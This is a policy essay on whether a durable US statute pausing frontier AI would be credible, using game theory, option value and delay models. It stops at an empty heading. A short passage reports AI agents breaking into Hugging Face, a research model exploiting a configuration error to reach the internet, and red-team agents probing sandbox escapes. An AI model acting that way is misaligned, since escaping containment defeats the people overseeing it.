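A ban that is hard to lift gives AI companies less reason to prepare for its end, and gives a rival country that would like to pause more reason to trust that the United States will keep pausing too. This is called the ban's commitment value. Weaker commitments on AI have had little of it because presidents and companies could end them at will. A statute should have more, but a rival still couldn't tell from the statute whether anyone was cheating, and some members of Congress could vote against a ban because it would be hard to lift.

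### Why a sincere government might drop its own pause

Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams or levees to protect anyone who moves there. People would live elsewhere if they believed this. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost. So they build, and the government builds the levees.

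Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used this example to explain a problem economists now call time inconsistency. A plan that is best when a government makes it can stop being best by the time it has to be carried out, even if the government's aims have not changed. The summary published for their Nobel Prize (2004) says many policy decisions have this problem, including those on taxes and interest rates.

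The government in the example is not being short-sighted. Its later decision is right for the situation it then faces, but people have already acted on their guess about what it would decide. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the government treats those earlier actions as settled when it makes its later decision, and so it ignores

omitted benefit = (change in people's earlier actions if they expect a firmer policy later) × (value to society of that change)

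If either factor is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting to decide. Otherwise it would do better to bind itself in advance. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, the public may come to see the government's promises as empty if no rule binds it.

A pause on AI could fail in the same way. Suppose a company can keep a research team and a data center ready for large training runs at a cost of $1 billion a year, and would earn $10 billion if the pause ended that year. Staying ready pays if the company thinks the chance of the pause ending that year is above 10%. If every developer does this, the government will face idle chips, worried lenders and determined lobbyists a few years later, and ending the pause will look more attractive than it did at the start. If the companies had put the chance at 2%, they would have sold the chips or moved to work that the pause allowed,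 and the government would be under less pressure.

The data center bill of March 2026 would address this problem directly by stopping companies from building the data centers.

Kydland and Prescott assume that the government's aims stay the same. In practice, elections change those aims, and Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration immediately alters people's expectations. A ban that takes 60 senators to repeal offers some protection against both the problem they describe and changes in the government's aims. The main argument against such a ban is that it would also hold if the danger turned out to be small.

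### How weaker commitments ended

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). That order rescinded 78 orders and memoranda in total, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's order did not pause anything, but a president could end a pause made by executive order just as quickly.

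Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted longer, from September 2023 to February 2026. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and its original text "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge.

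When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a company acting alone might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place. In the new policy, the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem", since the overall risk depends on what every developer does (Anthropic).

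The pledge had never been as firm as many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. They think an honest change was better than a promise the company would not have kept, but they worry that other firms will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

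This looks like time inconsistency. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when the most demanding thresholds were far away, and Anthropic rewrote it before reaching them. The company would reply that circumstances had changed, because the government action it had hoped for by then never came. Either way, outsiders now have less reason to rely on such promises. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worth nothing. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but competitors cannot count on it to do so, because it is also free to continue.

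OpenAI paused training twice. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and ten days later it restarted its largest planned run.

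The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI ended this pause too, resuming training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

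OpenAI may have been right to restart, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the fact, so a competitor that had stopped training in response to OpenAI's pause and relied on that announcement would have waited three weeks too long. Earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

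### When is it worth pausing?

A country that wants to pause has to consider what happens if its rival doesn't. Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause AI development or race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each would gain, where higher numbers are better.

| | Country B pauses | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A pauses** | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
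| **Country A races** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | 4 each |

Each country gets a payoff of 10 if both pause and 4 if both race. A country that races while the other pauses gets 7, and one that pauses while the other races gets 0. Each therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Both prefer a joint pause, but each needs enough assurance that the other will keep to it. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

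Let p be the chance that the other country holds to its pause. Then

value of pausing = 10p

value of racing = 7p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 3p

Pausing is at least as good as racing only if 10p is at least 4 + 3p, so the probability p must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. If each country puts p at 50%, pausing is worth 5 and racing 5.5, so both race even though each would prefer that both pause.

The required chance depends on how much a country loses by pausing alone and how much it gains by pausing when the other does:

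required chance = L ÷ (L + G)

L is the payoff when both race minus the payoff from pausing alone, here 4 − 0 = 4. G is the payoff when both pause minus the payoff from racing alone, here 10 − 7 = 3. The next table changes one payoff at a time.

| Change | L | G | Required chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Chip export controls cut the payoff from racing alone to 5 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
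| Early warning of cheating raises the payoff from pausing alone to 2 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Racing alone pays 9 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Racing alone pays 12 | 4 | −2 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, racing is better whatever the other country does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it because racing is better even for a country that trusts the other to pause. Real governments cannot put exact numbers on these outcomes, but they have to judge whether racing alone would be better than a joint pause.

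### What a statute adds, and what it cannot

An American pause helps to persuade a rival only if the rival expects it to last. For a five-year pause to have the 57% chance of holding that the game requires, the chance of its ending in any one year must be below about 11%. If a rival thinks there is a 20% chance each year that a president will revoke a pause made by executive order, it would give that pause a 33% chance of lasting five years. A statute with a 5% yearly chance of repeal or non-enforcement would have a 77% chance of lasting that long. Both yearly rates are guesses, but the statute's rate should be lower because repeal needs the consent of many people.

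Repeal is also public. A rival could follow a repeal bill through committee and both chambers, so it would have some warning before American companies could legally restart. A ban imposed by executive order would give less warning, because a president can revoke an order in an afternoon.

However, a statute can remain in force while somebody breaks it. A rival would have to worry about a secret military programme as well as repeal. If it put the chance that there was no such programme at 70%, and treated the two risks as independent, the chance that the United States was really pausing for the full five years would be

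0.77 × 0.70 = 0.54

That is just below the required chance of 57%. If inspections raised the 70% to 90%, the result would be about 70%. Inspections would also give early warning of cheating, which lowers the required chance. A verified agreement therefore does more than a domestic statute, even if the agreement is easier to leave.

The United States would need inspections even more than China would. Outsiders can estimate from the Senate's rules how hard it would be to repeal an American ban. But the Communist Party controls China's legislature, so Americans could infer little from a Chinese law against advanced AI about what China's leaders would do a few years later.

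### Which AI leaders would slow down if others did?

AI companies face a similar problem with one another, and a statute could help much more with this one because it would apply to every developer in the United States. Anthropic could pause without worrying that OpenAI would lawfully overtake it.

Several leaders of AI companies say they want this kind of assurance. By February 2026, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic had both offered conditional support for a pause or slowdown. Elon Musk of xAI said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

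Amodei went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

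None of them promised to stop. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) reports that Altman said AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Two other executives opposed a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company should make sure its own technology was safe, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, said that no new laws were needed.

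An executive risks little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else, since the condition may never be met. Still, these statements fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. Legislation could also remove a practical obstacle. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because passing laws takes time. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

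Governments have been less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. If each government believes what the other says in public, each probably puts the chance of a joint pause far below 57%.

### Would a rival exploit an American ban?

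The most obvious objection to a domestic statute is that it binds only American companies. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose predicted that the governments of countries outside a pause would invest heavily in AI to get ahead while they could, and that the least cautious researchers would go to work for laboratories there.

Some supporters of a short pause would limit its length so that the United States keeps its lead over China. If China were two years behind, the United States could pause for slightly less than two years. A ban that is hard to repeal does not suit this plan, because Congress might not be able to end it in time. The difficulty of repeal makes an American pause believable, but a rival that believed in the pause would also know it had plenty of time to catch up.

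Whether a rival would use that time depends on what it thinks would happen if it raced alone. With the payoffs above, China would do best to pause if it were sure the United States would too, since it would get 10 instead of 7. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 20 if it succeeds and 0 if it ends in disaster. A government that put the chance of disaster at 65% would value racing alone at 7 and prefer a joint pause, which is worth 10. If it put the chance at 5%, it would value racing alone at 19 and treat an American ban as an opportunity to race.

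Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that no government would race to build superintelligence if it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them. That example only partly supports their case, because North Korea did build the weapons, and a ban on superintelligence has to prevent it from being built. They accept that some governments might not be persuaded, so they want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force.

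Congress could enact export controls like those in the March data center bill without any other country's consent. They would partly address the problem by making it slower and more expensive for a country to race alone, though according to the Astral Codex Ten article they would probably slow China only a little.

Amodei would give up less. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to negotiate only what seems achievable. He thinks an agreement against narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit, much as Cold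 War treaties capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He ranks a full pause as hardest, according to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*.

A statute alone would therefore do little to restrain a government that thinks it can win the AI race safely. It would help more in negotiations with a government that shares the fear of advanced AI but doubts that Americans will keep their word.

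### Would a lasting ban be harder to pass?

Opponents have more to lose from a ban that they expect to last. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argued in 1998 that when governments expect an international agreement to last, they have more reason to keep to it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before they sign.

A rough formula for what a ban would cost the companies it affects is

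total cost = yearly loss ÷ (yearly chance that the ban ends + discount rate)

Making an already durable ban last even longer should not make companies fight it much harder, because they care most about what they would earn in the next few years. Suppose that a ban costs the industry $50 billion a year and that companies discount future earnings at 10% a year. If the ban has a 20% chance of ending each year, its total discounted cost is about $167 billion. If the chance is 5%, the cost doubles to $333 billion, so companies would have reason to spend a good deal more on defeating the bill. Lowering the chance from 5% to 2% extends the ban's expected life from 20 years to 50 but raises the cost by only a quarter, to $417 billion.

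Permanence could also drive away people who would otherwise support a pause. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated a chance of about 20% that AI would destroy the world, but a chance of more than 50% of death or severe social decline within a century if people never developed advanced AI. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot but was uneasy about a lasting one. Matthew Barnett saw the risk of an indefinite pause as a strong argument against most kinds of pause, though he was willing to consider licensing.

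Supporters have to weigh the chance of passing a ban against the chance that it will hold. Using the five-year figures above, suppose that a weak ban has a 50% chance of passing and a 33% chance of holding, and that a strong one has a 77% chance of holding:

weak ban: 0.50 × 0.33 ≈ 16%

strong ban: chance of passing × 0.77

The strong ban is more likely to be in place after five years unless its chance of passing is below about 21%. By this measure, supporters could accept losing many votes to make the ban harder to lift. They should be more cautious if a defeat would be hard to reverse, and Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums suggests that defeats often are.

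Sponsors could not avoid this choice by calling a ban with no end date a "pause". The name might reassure some voters, but the companies' lawyers would judge the law by its clause on how the ban ends.

Licensing might provoke less resistance than a total ban and still last. The Astral Codex Ten article points out that many industries remain heavily regulated forever and hardly anyone complains. Once a licensing system was running, some companies would have licences to protect, whereas a total ban would give them all the same reason to want it lifted.

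## What would a mistaken ban cost, and how does lock-in change the balance?

A mistaken ban on AI would do little harm if Congress could repeal it quickly, but if repeal took decades, the ban could do more harm than it was likely to prevent. Making a ban hard to lift can still be worthwhile when the danger is large and probably real. How large the danger must be depends partly on whose lives count. A delay of several decades can make sense for the sake of future generations, but it could leave people now alive worse off if superintelligence would have greatly extended their lives.

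### Two ways to get the end of a ban wrong

Congress could lift a ban too early, while the danger remains, or too late, after the danger has passed. Banning something that was never dangerous is an extreme case of lifting a ban too late, because the ban was unnecessary from the start.

Lifting a ban too early might do no harm, or it might lead to a disaster that no later law could undo. The harm from lifting it too late grows a little each year, as people go without medical treatments and higher incomes that advanced AI would have brought them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 62 million a year. Nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence could save, but any deaths that an earlier repeal would have prevented would be as irreversible as a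 disaster.

Legal lock-in makes a ban less likely to be lifted too early and more likely to be lifted too late. Forty-one senators can stop lobbyists from getting a ban repealed while it still matters, but they can also block repeal once the reasons for the ban no longer apply.

### Why waiting can be worth more than it seems

Economists have a standard argument for caution when one choice is permanent and the other isn't. Arrow and Fisher developed it for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

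Suppose a country can flood a valley for a dam now or decide in ten years. The dam will be worth 100 if demand for electricity grows and 20 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The untouched valley is worth 50 either way. Building now is worth 60 on average, which is more than the 50 from never building. Waiting until demand is known is worth 75 on average, because the country can build the dam if demand grows and get 100, or keep the valley if it doesn't and get 50.

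option value = average of the best choices − best of the average choices = 75 − 60 = 15

The country should therefore build now only if ten extra years of the dam are worth at least 15 more than ten extra years of the valley. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) shows that this option value is never negative and doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. It does depend on the country learning something by waiting and being free to act on what it learns.

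### Is a ban really the reversible choice?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often argue that we can lift the ban if it turns out to be a mistake, but may not get another chance if we build superintelligence and that turns out to be the mistake.

Put superintelligence in place of the dam and a world under a ban in place of the valley. Let s be the chance that Congress lifts the ban when the news about safety is good. If the news is bad, the ban stays and the country gets 50. If the news is good, it gets 100 when Congress acts and 50 when it doesn't. On average,

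value of banning first = 50 + 25s

Building at once is worth 60. Leaving aside what happens in the first ten years, banning first is better only if s, the chance of repeal within ten years of the good news, is above 40%. If Congress had a 10% chance of repealing the ban each year, s would be 65% and banning first would be worth about 66. If the yearly chance were 2%, which is closer to the rates at which legislatures repeal ordinary laws, s would be only 18% and banning first would be worth less than 55.

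If lobbyists could get the ban lifted regardless of the news, it would do no better than building at once, because the country would end up with superintelligence in the bad case as well as the good one, for an average of 60. To get the full 75, Congress has to keep the ban when the news is bad and lift it when the news is good.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, cites a warning that a series of decisions counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime and a real decision still to make. A ban on superintelligence with no expiry date leaves Congress the legal right to repeal it, but Congress may never have the votes to do so.

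Bans can also have permanent effects. The OECD points out that a policy's costs may be irreversible, as well as the damage it prevents. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) lists sunk investments alongside global warming and ecosystem changes as irreversible. A company that spent billions on equipment to comply with a ban could not get the money back after repeal. If banning and not banning are both partly irreversible, option value no longer automatically favours the ban, and legislators have to compare the permanent losses from each.

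People also have to learn something from waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means scaling up a technology and seeing what happens. Learning by doing risks a dangerous expansion that nobody can reverse, but waiting delays the benefits. A ban mostly rules out learning by doing above its threshold.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator that doesn't know how much a company has learned, or how far the company's interests differ from everyone else's. In their model, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and resetting the cap as evidence comes in. Of the policies that achieve this result, this cap is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later. A permanent ban on superintelligence works like a cap that stays the same whatever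 anyone learns, and Congress can't reset it as easily as the regulator in the model can.

How long waiting stays useful depends on how fast safety research progresses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its existing systems remain somewhat dangerous. If research lowers that danger at a rate m each month, a pause of δ months exposes the world to as much danger as

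(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

months at the starting level. At a rate of 10% a month, a 12-month pause adds the equivalent of about seven months of exposure, and development is safer afterwards. If research achieves nothing, the pause adds the full 12 months of exposure and makes nothing safer.

### A loose ban and a sticky one

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose the danger lasts 10 years and then disappears. A ban does 1 unit of harm in every year it is in force. It does 50 units of good if it lasts all 10 years and none if it ends sooner, because someone then builds the dangerous system.

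In each of those years, a loose ban has a 10% chance of being lifted prematurely. Once the danger has gone, Congress has a 50% chance of repealing it each year. For a sticky ban, the chances are 1% and 4%. American states have repealed their bans on nuclear power at a rate of about 4% a year since 2016, so the 4% figure for a sticky ban is plausible.

If e is the yearly chance of early lifting and q is the yearly chance of repeal once the danger has gone, the steps are:

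chance of lasting 10 years = (1 − e)^10

expected years in force while the danger lasts = (1 − (1 − e)^10) / e

expected years in force afterwards = (1 − e)^10 × (1 / q)

| | Loose ban | Sticky ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting 10 years | 0.9^10 = 35% | 0.99^10 = 90% |
| Expected benefit, if success is worth 50 | 17.4 | 45.2 |
| Expected cost while the danger lasts | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| Expected cost afterwards | 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 | 0.90 × 25 = 22.6 |
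| **Net result** | **+10.2** | **+13.0** |
| **Net result if success is worth 25** | **+1.5** | **−9.6** |

The sticky ban is slightly better than the loose ban when success is worth 50 units and much worse when it is worth 25. Stickiness raises the chance of success by 56 percentage points, which is worth about 28 units when success is worth 50 and 14 when it is worth 25. In both cases it also adds about 25 units of harm, nearly all of it in the years after the danger has passed. The two bans are equally good when success is worth about 45 units. If success is worth less than about 21, even the loose ban does more harm than good.

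The late repeal rate matters as much as the size of the danger. If Congress had a 10% chance of repealing the sticky ban each year instead of 4%, the ban would last 10 years too long on average rather than 25. Its net result would rise to about +27 if success is worth 50 and to +4 if success is worth 25, better than the loose ban in both cases.

The model also assigns no benefit to a ban that ends in year nine. That is reasonable if lifting the ban leads straight to a catastrophe, but a shorter ban might still give researchers useful time. If each year of the ban during the dangerous period yielded 5 units, the loose ban would net about +25 and the sticky one about +16. Lock-in is therefore most valuable when a partial pause has almost no benefit.

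The comparison so far has assumed that the danger is real. If it never existed, a loose ban would last 2 years on average and a sticky one 25, so the sticky ban would waste 23 more units. If the danger is real and success is worth 50 units, the sticky ban is better by only 2.8 units, so Congress would have to be about 89% sure of the danger to prefer it. If success were worth 500 units, the sticky ban would be better by about 253 units, and a chance of just over 8% that the danger is real would be enough.

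Much of the argument about a long pause is therefore about how valuable it is to prevent a disaster and how much is lost with each year of delay. People who disagree about the ban often estimate both very differently.

### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom estimates how much people who already exist would lose from delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids dying in surgery but still has a fatal disease.

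In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance of disaster. This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

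A high acceptable risk does not mean that people should take the risk today, since waiting might reduce it. Bostrom also works out the best delay. If m₀ is the yearly risk of death now, m₁ the risk after a successful launch, p₀ the chance of disaster today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, the best delay in years is

t* = (1 / r) × ln[p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies this formula to a range of cases.

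| Chance of disaster today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

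If the chance of disaster starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, close to the 10 years in the model of loose and sticky bans. That delay gives people now alive an expected 910 more years of life. Launching immediately, with a 50% chance of killing everyone, would give them 700, and a sticky ban that ended 25 years too late would give them about 608. On these assumptions, a repeal that late is worse for them than having no ban, because more than half of them would die before it came.

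Such figures are a reason to doubt the assumptions behind them. As Bostrom acknowledges, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he allows for this by giving extra years less weight the longer a life already is, the best delays get somewhat longer. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best delay in the 50% case would be about 19 years instead of 9.

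The best launch date also differs between people. The old and the ill have the most to lose from waiting, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

He advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of general human-level work, and then be ready to pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after that point, because researchers can then study the system itself. A pause that began now would use up time when, by his account, research is less productive.

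In a more complicated version of the model, repeated safety tests help decide when to launch. The best plan is then a rule, such as launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, and a ban that is hard to lift makes that less likely.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom's own claims are more limited. In a note to the online version of the paper, he writes that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk but set that aside, and that a final judgement would need to consider other factors.

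### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs income gains against the risk of extinction. In one example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to use it before stopping.

It should stop when one more year of growth is no longer worth the extra risk. That happens when

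value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Jones puts the ratio on the left at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because a second car adds less to a person's life than the first, while staying alive matters just as much.

The best stopping date depends on how fast extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years, during which incomes would rise 55-fold and the chance of extinction would be about a third. If extra income loses its value faster, at another rate economists commonly use, society should stop after four and a half years. Incomes would by then be 57% higher, and the chance of extinction over that period would be about 4%.

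A ban that only held back economic growth might therefore do much less harm than the lost income suggests. The harm would be much greater if AI would also have saved lives. Bostrom notes that in Jones's analysis, society should accept much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Higher incomes become less important as people get richer, but curing a fatal disease does not.

### What changes when future people count

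Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion 23 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that if people could eventually settle the surrounding group of galaxies, every second of delay would lose room for more than ten trillion human lives. He still argued for putting safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a long delay would waste only a tiny share of what extinction would. Reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

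On this view, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk of some other existential catastrophe that year. Damon Binder used this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised to find that it could still be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI, and he warned that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept higher risks.

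The table again starts from a 50% chance of disaster that falls by 10% a year, and changes only what people risk by waiting. The second row assumes that other existential dangers add up to 0.1% a year. The third uses about 0.7% a year, the annual equivalent of Scott Alexander's estimate of a 50% chance of death or severe decline within a century, if we treat severe decline as permanent.

| Who counts | What waiting risks each year | Best delay | Risk of AI disaster at launch |
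|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% die from all causes | 9 years | 19% |
| All future people | 0.1% chance of another existential catastrophe | 38 years | Under 1% |
| All future people | 0.7% chance of another existential catastrophe | 20 years | 6% |

A sticky ban that survived its first 10 years would last about 35 in total. That is about 25 years too long for people alive today, but about right for someone who counts future generations and thinks the other dangers are small. This calculation assumes that safety research would keep progressing for decades, whereas Bostrom expects the easier problems to run out. If progress stopped after 15 years, the rest of the delay would bring only the other dangers.

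*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay, criticises the assumptions behind Bostrom's 2003 argument. Bostrom's argument assumes that people now alive are replaceable by others, that events in the distant future matter as much as events today, that twice as many settled galaxies would be twice as good, and that a long delay would not change how good the eventual civilisation was. Barnett finds the last assumption especially weak. If human values are so fragile that we could easily fail to give them to an AI, they might also change beyond recognition during a million years of waiting.

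Most governments give far less weight to distant generations than Bostrom did in 2003, but they care about children and the country's survival. A legislator with these concerns would probably want a delay between the extremes in the table.

People may also disagree about who counts as a future person. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists the risk of permanence as one argument against a moratorium on creating digital minds, because a permanent one would be a major loss if the existence of such minds would be a great moral good.

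### Permanent stagnation

Someone who cares mostly about the distant future can tolerate a ban that is lifted late, but not one that is never lifted. In 2003, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2013 paper, he listed both extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches its full technological ability, as types of existential catastrophe. Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). One of his examples of a bad permanent future is a world that gives up technological progress altogether and so remains exposed to natural disasters until one destroys it.

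If permanent stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction, the sum is short:

net effect on the future = reduction in the risk of extinction − chance that the ban becomes permanent

A ban that cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points and had a 1% chance of lasting forever would be well worth having. If the chance of lasting forever were 10%, the same ban would do more harm than good. Lasting 50 years too long would hardly change whether the ban was worth having.

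An American statute alone is unlikely to last forever. Even at a repeal rate of 2% a year, the chance of a law surviving for 1,000 years is about 1 in 600 million. Repeal rates can fall as laws age, but other countries could build the technology in the meantime. Barnett thinks a permanent pause would need a very stable world government whose citizens, over centuries, came to see technological stasis as natural. He does not find this particularly plausible, but he finds it odd that people who worry about existential risk would risk it.

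Bostrom (2026) considers how a pause might become a permanent ban. A pause by a single leading company ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it came from a broad political movement against AI that also stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. A strictly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

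He also describes how a ban could continue without anyone choosing to make it permanent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy adults with decades left to live, who have good personal reasons to wait another 20 years. By the time they are old, a younger group has replaced them and wants to wait as well. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but it might not if a single international body controlled the timing.

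### What it would take to enforce a long ban

A long ban may also get harder to enforce each year. Barnett's argument that it would eventually require a world police state rests on the falling cost of training AI. He estimated in 2023 that 10^24 operations, which might one day be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities, cost about $1 million. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if governments raised the cost of chips by 1,000%, technical progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms would be even harder to stop, because they often come from small experiments and published papers. Governments would have to monitor research that most people regard as free speech.

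Barnett also worries that the harm from a ban would outlast it. East and West Germany had similar political cultures before their division, but decades of communist rule left differences that still show in how people vote. A surveillance state that enforced an AI ban might likewise leave distrust and corruption behind after the ban ended. He accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he does not think the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough.

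Nora Belrose listed further dangers in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarises. Companies inside a pausing country could run illegal laboratories using hardware abroad. Countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that had not. Deciding when to lift the pause could become a partisan fight with little connection to safety researchers' findings. She thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none so far has led to global tyranny.

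Alexander thinks it is silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or having no effect. He expects voters to abandon a ban once it interferes with their laptops and gaming computers. But he is not entirely reassured, because California has largely managed to prevent most new housing without a police state, which people a century ago would have thought impossible.

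MIRI gives another reply in its draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It concedes that a government could abuse powers to track chips and monitor researchers. But it argues that the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, since a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. It suggests limiting the risk of government abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight.

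These worries apply mainly to long, worldwide bans. For the first few years, regulators could enforce an American statute by inspecting large data centers, much as they inspect other industrial sites. Enforcement would become more burdensome if smaller computers became powerful enough to train forbidden systems. In the model of loose and sticky bans, with success worth 50, doubling the yearly cost from 1 to 2 once the danger has gone lowers the loose ban's result only slightly, from +10.2 to +9.5, but lowers the sticky ban's from +13 to about −10.

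### When the danger seems overwhelming

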